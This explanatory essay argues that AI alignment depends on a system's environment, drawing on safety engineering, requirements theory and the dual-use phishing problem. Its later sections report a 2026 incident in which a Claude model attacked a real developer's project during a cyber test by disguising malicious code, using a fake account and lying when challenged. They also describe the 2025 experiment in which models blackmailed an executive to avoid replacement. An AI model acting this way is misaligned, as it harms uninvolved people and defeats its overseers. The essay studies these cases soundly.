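# Alignment as a property of an AI system in its environment

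## What it means to say that alignment depends on the environment

AI alignment research tries to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people want, or at least to avoid doing what people would find unacceptable. In most of its methods, developers work on the system itself by changing the training data or training objective and then testing the outputs. Some researchers argue that this can solve only part of the problem, because whether a system behaves well also depends on who uses it and what surrounds it. If they are right, nobody can certify a system as aligned by examining only the system.

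A simple robot shows how alignment can depend on the environment. It is programmed to drive forward unless its front sensor detects an obstacle. In a corridor this works well enough, because the robot stops when it meets a wall or a person. At the top of a staircase the sensor detects only empty air, so the robot drives off the edge. The program is the same in both places, and the sensor reading at the top of the stairs is the same as in a clear corridor. An engineer could read every line of the robot's code and still not know whether it was safe, because that also depends on the building it operates in.

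The robot's program, taken by itself, is an *artifact*. For a modern AI system, the artifact consists of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the code and the architecture. It implements a *policy*, a rule that takes whatever the system has observed so far and returns an action. The *environment* is everything outside the artifact that affects the consequences of its outputs. This includes the stairs, users, other software and physical facts such as friction. An *affordance* is something the environment lets a system do. A staircase lets the robot fall, and a gate across the top removes that affordance without changing the robot. A language model gains affordances when somebody connects it to the internet or lets it move money.

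"Aligned" has two senses. A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principals (the people it acts for) want, whatever the result. It has *outcome alignment* if its effects are acceptable. A robot trying to carry tea to its owner might mistake the gap at the top of the stairs for floor and fall. It would have intent alignment but not outcome alignment. A robot that tries to cause harm but is locked in an empty room has bad intent, though its outcomes are harmless.

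Researchers often split the problem of intent into outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* means that the objective developers train on matches what they want. *Inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues that objective rather than another goal that scored equally well in training. The tea-carrying robot could have both and still fall, because neither ensures that it has information about the stairs.

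### Three claims that people run together

"Alignment depends on the environment" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Outcome alignment is a relation between a system and its environment.
- (b) Nobody can guarantee outcomes without making assumptions about the environment.
- (c) The AI system itself must contain a model of the world.

Safety engineers have long taken (a) for granted. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, points out that a gun fired in an empty desert is safe and the same gun fired in a crowded mall is not, though it is equally reliable in both places. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution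 may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the point to AI models, arguing that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety is meaningless without a specified context. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model.

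Claim (a) leaves room for that reply. If we hold one side of a relation fixed, what remains is a property of the other side. "Safe in buildings without stairs" describes the robot, just as "fragile" describes a glass by what would happen if someone dropped it. The difficulty is practical, because there are so many environments to hold fixed. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a "safety element out of context", meaning a part whose eventual use they don't yet know. McDermid and colleagues found this harder than analysing a finished design. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A manufacturer might fit one motor to every wheel, or one to the back axle and one to each front wheel, or drive the rear wheels only, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement.

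Claim (c) is about where knowledge of the environment is held, and the staircase robot shows that it doesn't follow directly from (b). The robot has no map and no concept of a floor, but it is safe in a building if a surveyor checks that there are no drops and that everything the robot could hit is tall enough for its sensor to detect. The model of the world is in the surveyor's report. There are separate arguments that a capable controller needs its own model, and Leveson lists having a model among the four conditions for controlling any process, but a person can accept (a) and (b) without accepting those arguments.

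### Why no policy is safe in every world

Claim (b) has a short proof. Call a *world* a full description of what the system would observe and what each of its possible actions would lead to, and let *W* be the set of all worlds the system might be in. Suppose the system first observes *o*. The premise is that for every action available to the system, including doing nothing, *W* contains a world that begins with *o* and in which that action does unacceptable harm.

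After observing *o*, any policy returns some action, which may be to do nothing. By the premise, *W* contains a world that begins with *o* and in which that action does harm, so the policy is unsafe in that world. Therefore, no policy is safe in every world in *W*.

A guarantee of safe outcomes must therefore cover a smaller set of worlds, and whoever gives it has to specify that set by describing how the environment may respond to what the system does. A mathematical description of this kind is called a *world model*. Choosing actions at random does not make a guarantee across all worlds possible. If a policy chooses at random among *n* actions, at least one action has a probability of 1/*n* or more, and there is a world in which that action does harm.

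The argument depends heavily on the words "begins with *o*", because a system that can tell two worlds apart can act differently in each. Leveson mentions an automated train whose doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. Opening the doors is harmful in one world and keeping them shut is harmful in another, as the premise requires. A door controller with a speed sensor and a fire alarm can tell these worlds apart and choose correctly in each, but the argument fails here only if the sensors are right. There is also a world in which the speed sensor reads zero while the train is moving, and an engineer who sets that world aside has made an assumption about the environment. In a real case of a misleading sensor, the Mars Polar Lander's software treated noise as a sign of touchdown and shut down the descent engines while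 the spacecraft was still above the surface.

Whether doing nothing can be harmful depends on what counts as harm. A robot that stands still can block a fire exit, and a medical pump that stops can kill the patient. But if "harm" covers only what a system actively causes, standing still is harmless in every world, so the premise is false and a robot that never moves is safe everywhere. This gap in the argument doesn't help anyone who wants a useful machine. Leveson remarks that the surest protection against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb is not to build one. As long as each of the other actions is harmful in some world that fits the observations, the proof still applies to any policy that ever takes one of them.

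Another objection is that the worlds in question are far-fetched. For example, a robot's gentle bump against a skirting board might set off a bomb. The proof assigns no probabilities, so it treats that world the same as one with stairs. Claim (b) is therefore modest. It shows that someone has to rule out the wired skirting board, but it doesn't show whether that is difficult. Often it's easy, and a guarantee can be good even if it rests on an obvious fact about buildings.

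A world model can also simply list what might happen, without assigning probabilities. Engineers then try to prove the system safe for every possibility on the list. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities *Knightian uncertainty*. A longer list makes the guarantee stronger but the proof harder. Designers of self-driving cars already work with something similar, the "operational design domain", which McDermid and colleagues describe as the range of road layouts, speed limits, weather and other conditions within which engineers assess the car. The assessment doesn't apply outside that range.

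A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, for instance that the robot's wheels never leave the floor. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves or bounds the extent to which a system meets the safety specification, relative to the world model. Because the proof is relative to the world model, changing the model can mean that the proof is about a different environment.

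### What architecture alone can guarantee

Some properties hold in every world. A program whose only loop runs at most a thousand times, with a fixed amount of work on each pass, will halt wherever it is run. If a few lines of code cut off a language model's answer at 500 words, no user or prompt can get a longer one. The proof above doesn't apply to such properties, because its premise is about harm, and whether an action does harm varies from world to world.

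An *input-output specification* is a requirement that mentions only what goes into an artifact and what comes out, such as "Stop when the front sensor reads blocked." Engineers can establish that a program meets such a requirement by *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input, whereas testing covers only a sample. An *input-outcome specification* is a requirement about what happens in the world as a result of an output, such as "Never injure anyone." No proof about code alone can establish that this requirement is met.

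Even the guarantee of halting applies only to the program, not the hardware that runs it. A faulty chip in an American missile-warning system once inserted random digits into the count of incoming Soviet missiles, and no proof about software would have prevented that. Under the definitions used here, the chip is part of the environment. The assumption that hardware executes code as written is also a small world model, supported by a lot of evidence.

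People can easily mistake a proof about a system's inputs and outputs for a proof about outcomes. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described this temptation in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He noted that human operators are hard to describe formally, which pushes designers towards specifications about internal actions, such as raising a certain line by three volts. But everyone wants the system to launch a missile only if the attack is real.

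### Where engineers met the problem first

Smith wrote for a conference of physicians on unintentional nuclear war, and began with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was headed for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers hadn't anticipated.

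Smith argues that a proof that the software was correct would not have helped. Programmers write a program and its specification in terms of the same model of the world. A "proof of correctness" shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, so it establishes only that the two descriptions agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness". The model at Thule left out the moon, and a proof based on that model would very probably have left it out as well.

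A specification can fail in two ways, and Smith gives an example of each. First, it may not capture what people want. A program asked for two numbers that multiply to give 14 may return 1 and 14, with a valid proof that they meet the specification. If the number 1 is forbidden, the program may return −1 and −14. Second, the specification may omit the setting. A contract might require a refrigerator to keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer then puts a running toaster inside, turns the refrigerator upside down, or unplugs it, and complains that it is too warm. Most people would blame the use and not the refrigerator, but then the contract needs to describe proper use. Smith concludes that whoever models the artifact also has to model the relevant part of the world around it.

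Peter Ladkin, discussing the paper, calls Smith's conclusion about verification drastic, and it does go further than the argument requires. Smith shows that a proof assumes its model of the world is correct. Engineers can still add the radar beam and the moon to the model and prove something about those as well, though they would then have to defend the larger model by observation. Smith thought the best evidence for a system was a long record of working in its actual setting. He did not consider simulation a substitute, because it rests on the same sort of model that is in doubt.

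The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave turned the point into a working method in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995). They consider the software for a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software detects when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It can't detect that someone has entered, so a requirement that mentions entries can't serve as a specification for the programmer.

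Jackson and Zave bridge the gap with facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does. Each entry needs a push of its own, so entries can't outnumber pushes. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, provided that the lock and unlock signals have alternated properly. And hydraulic damping puts at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. These facts allow a specification that mentions only events at the machine's edge. When pushes equal coins, the software must not unlock the barrier, and if the barrier is already unlocked, the software must lock it within 760 milliseconds. The general rule has the form

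*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where *E* stands for the properties of the environment, *S* for the specification, *R* for the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. In the vocabulary of AI safety, *E* is a world model, *S* an input-output specification and *R* an input-outcome specification. A proof of the whole line is *closed-loop verification*, which covers a system and its environment as they act on each other over time. A proof that the code meets *S* covers the artifact alone.

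Suppose the damping fluid leaks, so that a second visitor can push after 300 milliseconds. The software waits 700 milliseconds before it locks the barrier, so people are getting into the zoo without paying. The software still meets its specification, and any proof about the code is still valid.

Zave and Jackson gave the full framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Its definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page sets out for students, distinguish domain knowledge from requirements by grammar. Domain knowledge, the *E* of the rule, describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", while a requirement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. Zave says the paper shows that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) still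 teach the rule, using the example of a park turnstile, and their list of assumptions includes that the coin is worth a dollar.

The method also explains how assumptions become hidden. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a specification as something that lets a programmer build the machine without any further knowledge of the environment. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the programmer, and anyone who later verifies the program against *S*, may never realise that the 760 milliseconds is a fact about hydraulics that could stop being true.

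Leveson came to much the same view by studying accidents. The blogger egdaylight quotes a magazine column in which Leveson traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. In the 2012 book, Leveson calls safety "a system property, not a component property" and argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, but on this account it is meaningless to speak of the valve's safety without saying which plant it is in. That is a little too strong, because one can call a valve safe for a range of plants, as long as one states the range.

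One of the book's cases, a ferry accident, resembles the staircase robot. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took water onto the car deck and capsized, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. The accident report speculated that people on the *Herald*'s car deck would probably have had time to notice the doors and close them if the ship had been travelling below 18 knots and out of shallow water. The captain assumed that the doors were shut. They were out of sight of the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them. Such a light would have been a simple *run-time monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a safety judgement still hold.

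## The email that can be marketing or phishing

The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could not see from the wheelhouse whether the bow doors were closed. Similarly, a language model that drafts an email may not see the part that does the damage, which can be on a web page the model never receives.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in their 2024 Normal Tech essay. A phishing email tricks its reader into giving away a password or installing malicious software. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, using public information to tailor them to a particular person. A typical message tells the reader that a project deadline is close and they need to click a link or open an attachment. An honest project manager might send the same words. The malicious content is in the linked page or the attachment, which the person requesting the email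 has no reason to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even if a model never produced a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Nobody in these examples needs a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules.

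The essay is mainly about misuse, which for Narayanan and Kapoor includes students getting a model to do their homework. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also make exceptions for some kinds of misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to produce them, and the essay puts memorised copyrighted text in the same category. It originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader's comment, because a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented.

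### The same words in two worlds

The example generalizes to any *filter*, meaning any rule that allows or refuses a request based only on the request and the model's output. The filter might be a separate program or a tendency to refuse that the model acquired in training. The same request and output could occur in two worlds, one where the link leads to a real sign-up page and one where it leads to a fake login page that steals passwords. Because the filter receives the same input in both worlds, it has to make the same decision in both, which means either refusing the honest sender or helping the thief.

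The argument that no policy is safe in every world assumed that every action does harm somewhere. Here, by contrast, the filter has a safe option, since nobody can use a model for phishing if it refuses to write any emails. But the filter can't both stop the thief and serve the honest sender.

Suppose 10,000 people each send a request, all the requests look identical, and 50 are phishing. A filter that allows everything lets all 50 through, and one that refuses everything turns away 9,950 legitimate requests. If the filter refuses half of the requests at random, it stops 25 phishing requests on average and turns away 4,975 legitimate ones. Whatever share it refuses, it turns away on average 199 legitimate requests for each phishing request it stops.

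Refusal is therefore worthwhile only if stopping one malicious request prevents more than 199 times as much harm as one mistaken refusal causes. This comparison should count only the harm that the refusal prevents. A successful phishing attack can do a lot of harm, but most phishing emails fail, and a phisher whom one model turns away can use another model or write the email by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend assessing "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible.

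The same reasoning can lead to a different conclusion about intimate images. A model that can't check consent has to treat all requests for nudes alike, but Narayanan and Kapoor think refusing them all is a reasonable tradeoff, while they find it hard to justify refusing all requests to write emails.

The argument's scope depends on how many malicious requests really are identical to legitimate ones. A more capable model may notice a suspicious detail that a simple filter misses, such as an odd request to imitate a particular company's style. When there are no such details, even the best possible reasoner could conclude only that 0.5% of these requests are malicious, without knowing which.

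### Answers that help only honest people

The argument so far takes the output as fixed, but perhaps the model could give a different answer that is useful to an honest person and useless to a malicious one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to help a user who wanted to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and wanted to be prepared, it listed the tactics to expect, which a bully could copy. The researchers then asked for an answer that would help only a sincere user. The model replied that this was impossible but that it could get close, and its suggestions included keeping brief notes and talking to a manager.

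Mattsson and colleagues tested whether the trade-off is unavoidable by studying games between a defender and an attacker in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players have limited computing ability. An AI advises them, and because it can't tell who is asking, both can read everything it gives out. The researchers proved that in almost all such games, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. So if the AI's advice always lets the defender find their best strategy, it also always lets the attacker find theirs, provided the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender.

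The theorem would matter little if attackers could already find their best strategy without help. Whether they can depends on an open question about which problems are inherently slow to solve, and most computer scientists expect an answer that implies attackers can't.

The theorem also concerns an AI that gives the defender everything needed to play perfectly. Mattsson and colleagues show with another game that partial disclosure can work better. The game has four equally likely situations. In two of them, a defender who knows the situation always wins, and in the other two, an attacker who knows it always wins. Each side wins half the time if neither knows the situation, and also if the AI always announces it. But if the AI announces it only in the two situations that favour the defender, the defender wins three-quarters of the time. The AI can do this without knowing who is listening,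 as long as it knows which facts are more useful for defence than for attack.

This is harder to do with phishing. A marketer and a phisher both want the reader to click, so a less persuasive email is worse for both. The model could add a line telling readers to check the web address before they enter a password. That line would hurt the phisher more than the marketer, but the phisher would delete it.

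### Adding context

A filter can separate the honest sender from the phisher if it receives something that differs between them. Suppose it can open the link, and it recognises 45 of the 50 phishing pages but wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones, which is 199 pages. It then lets 5 malicious emails through and turns away between four and five honest people for each malicious one, down from 199 honest people for each malicious one before.

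To build this filter, engineers need a description of how phishing pages differ from other pages. They also have to assume that the page the filter opens is the page the recipient will see. An attacker can put up a harmless page while the filter is checking and replace it an hour later. Then the two worlds look the same to the filter again, and the original argument applies. Adding context means modelling more of the world, which requires further assumptions, just as the zoo's turnstile software depended on a fact about damping fluid.

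Account history is another source of context. Normal Tech argues that it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to prevent it request by request. Investigators may have hundreds of an account's requests to examine, and if an attack has taken place, they can use it as evidence of what the user intended. The provider can then suspend the account, although some of the emails will already have gone out. Mattsson and colleagues also point out that an attacker might behave well for several rounds to obtain valuable advice later, and has reason to do so whenever the advice is worth more than the effort of pretending. So a history of good behaviour is useful evidence only if it is hard to fake.

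*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from this problem. Safety training teaches models to consider context, but they usually infer it from the request, which the attacker writes. Wybitul proposes using credentials that are harder to fake. In a first version, everyday content would need no verification, but for advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, an institution would have to confirm the user's affiliation. Wybitul acknowledges the drawbacks of less privacy, unequal access, and trouble for users whose harmless requests the system misclassifies.

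Requiring credentials seems promising for virology, where comparatively few people need the advanced material and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. It would do little about phishing, because almost everyone has a legitimate reason to write emails, and a system that demanded credentials for them would be nearly as restrictive as one that refused to write them. A credential also shows who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they plan to do.

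Another option is to give the model itself much more information about its user. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would make it easier to judge a user's intent. But the extra information would also violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and create a new way to steal personal data.

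Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. For phishing, they recommend email scanners, lists of known malicious web addresses, browser protections and user training. A scanner at the recipient's end can examine the link, which the model that wrote the text could not. But the scanner can't separate two emails that look the same to it either. Its advantage is the information it has, so the argument supports placing defences outside the model only where the useful information is outside the model.

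As AI systems do more of the work, a user might ask an agent to write the email and also build the fake login page. The malicious part then passes through the model, which may be a good place to stop it. An attacker can respond by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts. In the phishing attack that the 2025 essay describes, only the attacker's own code connects the steps, so no model receives the whole plan.

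### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the Normal Tech essay in May 2024 with *ai safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe agrees with much of the essay but objects to blanket statements about where safety measures belong. In O'Keefe's view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the wider system or the setting where people use it, and choosing well takes skill and attention to the case.

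This claim is about where to act. It is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim, which is about what anyone can establish by examining a model. Suppose that 20 of the 50 phishers are careless enough to ask openly for a fake security notice from a bank. A model trained to refuse such requests would stop those 20 with little effect on anyone else. The other 30 would send requests that look like everybody else's, so the model still wouldn't be safe against phishing, but developers would have had good reason to train it that way. *AI as Normal Technology* grants that alignment can make things harder for casual attackers.

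O'Keefe's position is strongest when an output is harmful in every context, or when so few people have a good use for it that refusing everyone does little harm. A developer can then deal with the problem once, in the model, without relying on every email provider and website to catch the harmful outputs. The requirement "Never produce this type of image" also refers only to outputs, so it describes the artifact, even if current training methods don't enforce it perfectly.

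Narayanan and Kapoor are right about text that honest and dishonest people both need. No training method can make a model distinguish between identical requests, so a developer can't promise that a model that writes emails will never help a phisher. Their recommendation that defences should be "primarily" outside models has less support, because it covers misuse as a whole and phishing is an unusually favourable example for their case. The harmful text in phishing is ordinary, and the demand for ordinary emails is enormous.

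They have largely kept their view since 2024. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the limits of model alignment inherent and unlikely to be fixable. In 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they allowed that restricting access to advanced AI systems might help in the short run. They don't expect the benefit to last, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the most capable closed ones. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favoured a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. That sounds closer to O'Keefe's position than the title of the 2024 essay did, but none of these later essays withdraws the argument about missing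 context.

### Facts that nobody knows yet

In the phishing case, the phisher knows the missing fact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a case where nobody does. A pharmaceutical company developing a treatment uses an AI system to improve how a protein binds to its target. Given what everyone knows at the time, this may be entirely harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related binding interaction, or people discover that such a pathogen already existed in the wild. The same help could now be useful for causing disease as well as treating it.

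None of the remedies for phishing would have helped here, because the company is honest, its account history is clean and its credentials are real. Even a filter with all the information that the company, the AI developer and every virologist had could still lack the crucial fact.

The example shows that outcome alignment can depend on unknown facts, including facts about the future. Großmann takes it as one reason to call alignment ill-defined, but a question can have a clear meaning even when its answer depends on things nobody can predict. Whether a bridge will stand for fifty years, for instance, depends on future earthquakes. The assistant's intent alignment is unaffected, since the assistant was trying to help develop a treatment before anyone discovered the pathogen.

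Großmann also separates alignment with a target fixed in advance from harm judged in hindsight. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called this aligned with their intentions. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, anyone judging only by results would have to relabel the system as misaligned, and would also have to decide how many years of results to count. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, where people are judged by what they could have known when they acted, and therefore recommends assessing systems against targets fixed beforehand.

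A target fixed in advance makes alignment easier to test, but it can only reflect what people knew when they set it. A developer might require the assistant to refuse help with any binding interaction on a current list of those that dangerous pathogens use, and testers can check whether it does. When virologists discover the new pathogen, the assistant will still meet the old requirement, even though some of the help it gives has become dangerous. Somebody then has to add the interaction to the list and test the assistant again, but this does nothing about the help it has already given. Because the list can change, a certificate of compliance needs to state which version it refers to.

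## The same model in different settings: the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident

The pharmaceutical company's assistant couldn't have known about a pathogen that nobody had discovered. In July 2026, by contrast, an AI agent attacked a stranger's software project despite having plenty of evidence that the stranger was real.

The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells to a restricted group of customers for cybersecurity work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several models could break into computer networks. It gave them capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from a simulated corporate network.

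The agent could run any command on a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then but no longer does, and that the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had instructed the models to stay off the internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off-limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs in which it received these instructions.

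In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and began searching the internet for anything connected with the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how a keyword match led it to one software developer and then to another, neither connected with AISI. The agent planned to insert malicious code into the second developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network. Over 34 hours it submitted the code disguised as a bug fix and used a fake account to vouch for it. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and tried again. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

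If AISI had invented the maintainer as a character in the exercise, the same actions could have been a legitimate solution, so whether they were acceptable depended on a fact outside the model, as it does with the link in a phishing email. Unlike a model that drafts a phishing email, which may have no evidence about the link, Mythos 5 had a good deal of evidence about the maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still went on treating the developers as part of the scenario.

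AISI ran seven models 122 times and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are a weak basis for comparing the two models because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI's report doesn't establish that they ran under matching conditions, and one Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the actions. The share of runs is a better measure. Mythos 5 acted outside its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Even these figures mix the effect of the model with the effect of the set-up. To separate the two, researchers have to run one model in several settings, which measures the effect of the environment, and several models in one setting, which measures the effect of the model.

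### One model, told different things

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of both kinds, which AISI ran after the incident. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long-running agent's work grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access generated the responses to the model's actions.

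They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the developers, with neutral ones. Then they added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the connection was to the live public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They did 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications.

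The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. It took about four clarifications before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm, and the clarifications did not change whether it attacked.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A few lines of text cut the rate from 100% to 12%, with no change to the model's weights. This is good evidence that the environment matters, and also that an instruction is an unreliable safeguard, because the model continued in those three runs despite the prohibition.

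These runs began late in the attack, after the agent had chosen its target and posted a deceptive bug report, so they are poor evidence about how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack. The researchers also counted preparation as continuing the attack. Everyone in the replays was simulated, so the model happened to be correct when it called the maintainer simulated.

Its reasons were still bad. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was a planted AI, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the year really was 2026. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, that the maintainer was simulated.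 Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They also found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. A second model reviewed what the agent had observed in 25 of these runs, and judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them and in favour of one in only one run.

### What the model could reach

The replays changed what Mythos 5 was told but not the actions that appeared to be available to it. In every replay, it could try to submit code to a stranger's project, although only the simulator would receive the code.

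The evidence on real changes in affordances comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machine online. In one case, according to Forkast, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public index and 15 real systems downloaded it. Anthropic first described what had happened as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later analysis found that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite that analysis as agreeing with their own.

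Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe beyond those four. Dividing 4 by 481 million doesn't measure Claude's tendency to attack strangers, because in most of those transcripts the model presumably had neither an internet connection nor a reason to attack anyone.

XenoSpectrum reports that AISI cut off internet access in its capture-the-flag tests after the July incident. This should prevent the same kind of harm whatever the model tries to do, but it doesn't change what the model would try. It also depends on the network actually being closed. In Anthropic's four incidents, people at the company and its evaluation partner wrongly believed that it was, so the assumption *E* in their safety argument (*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*) was false.

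### Several models in the same scenarios

AISI ran eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the July behaviour was specific to Mythos 5. Each model had a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

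| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
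| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

Differences this large in the same scenarios must come mostly from the models. Anthropic's own replays of the July incident support this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs replayed from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The trend over time differs by company. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% and then 32%.

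The rates are harder to interpret for models that recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody will get hurt, which would make the measured rate too high. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The measured rate would be too low if a model held back because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but the later Anthropic models raised it much more often.

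XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while AISI can't rule out that these models were cautious because they recognised the test. The published rates fit both explanations. In AISI's data, most of the newer models gave scope or harm as their main reason for stopping. This favours Anthropic's explanation, but a model that suspected a test would also have good reason to give those answers.

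### The blackmail experiment of 2025

A year earlier, researchers had encountered the problem of models recognizing tests. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email account. Each model's instructions set the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. The researchers then counted how often the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement.

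In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In control runs, where the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone.

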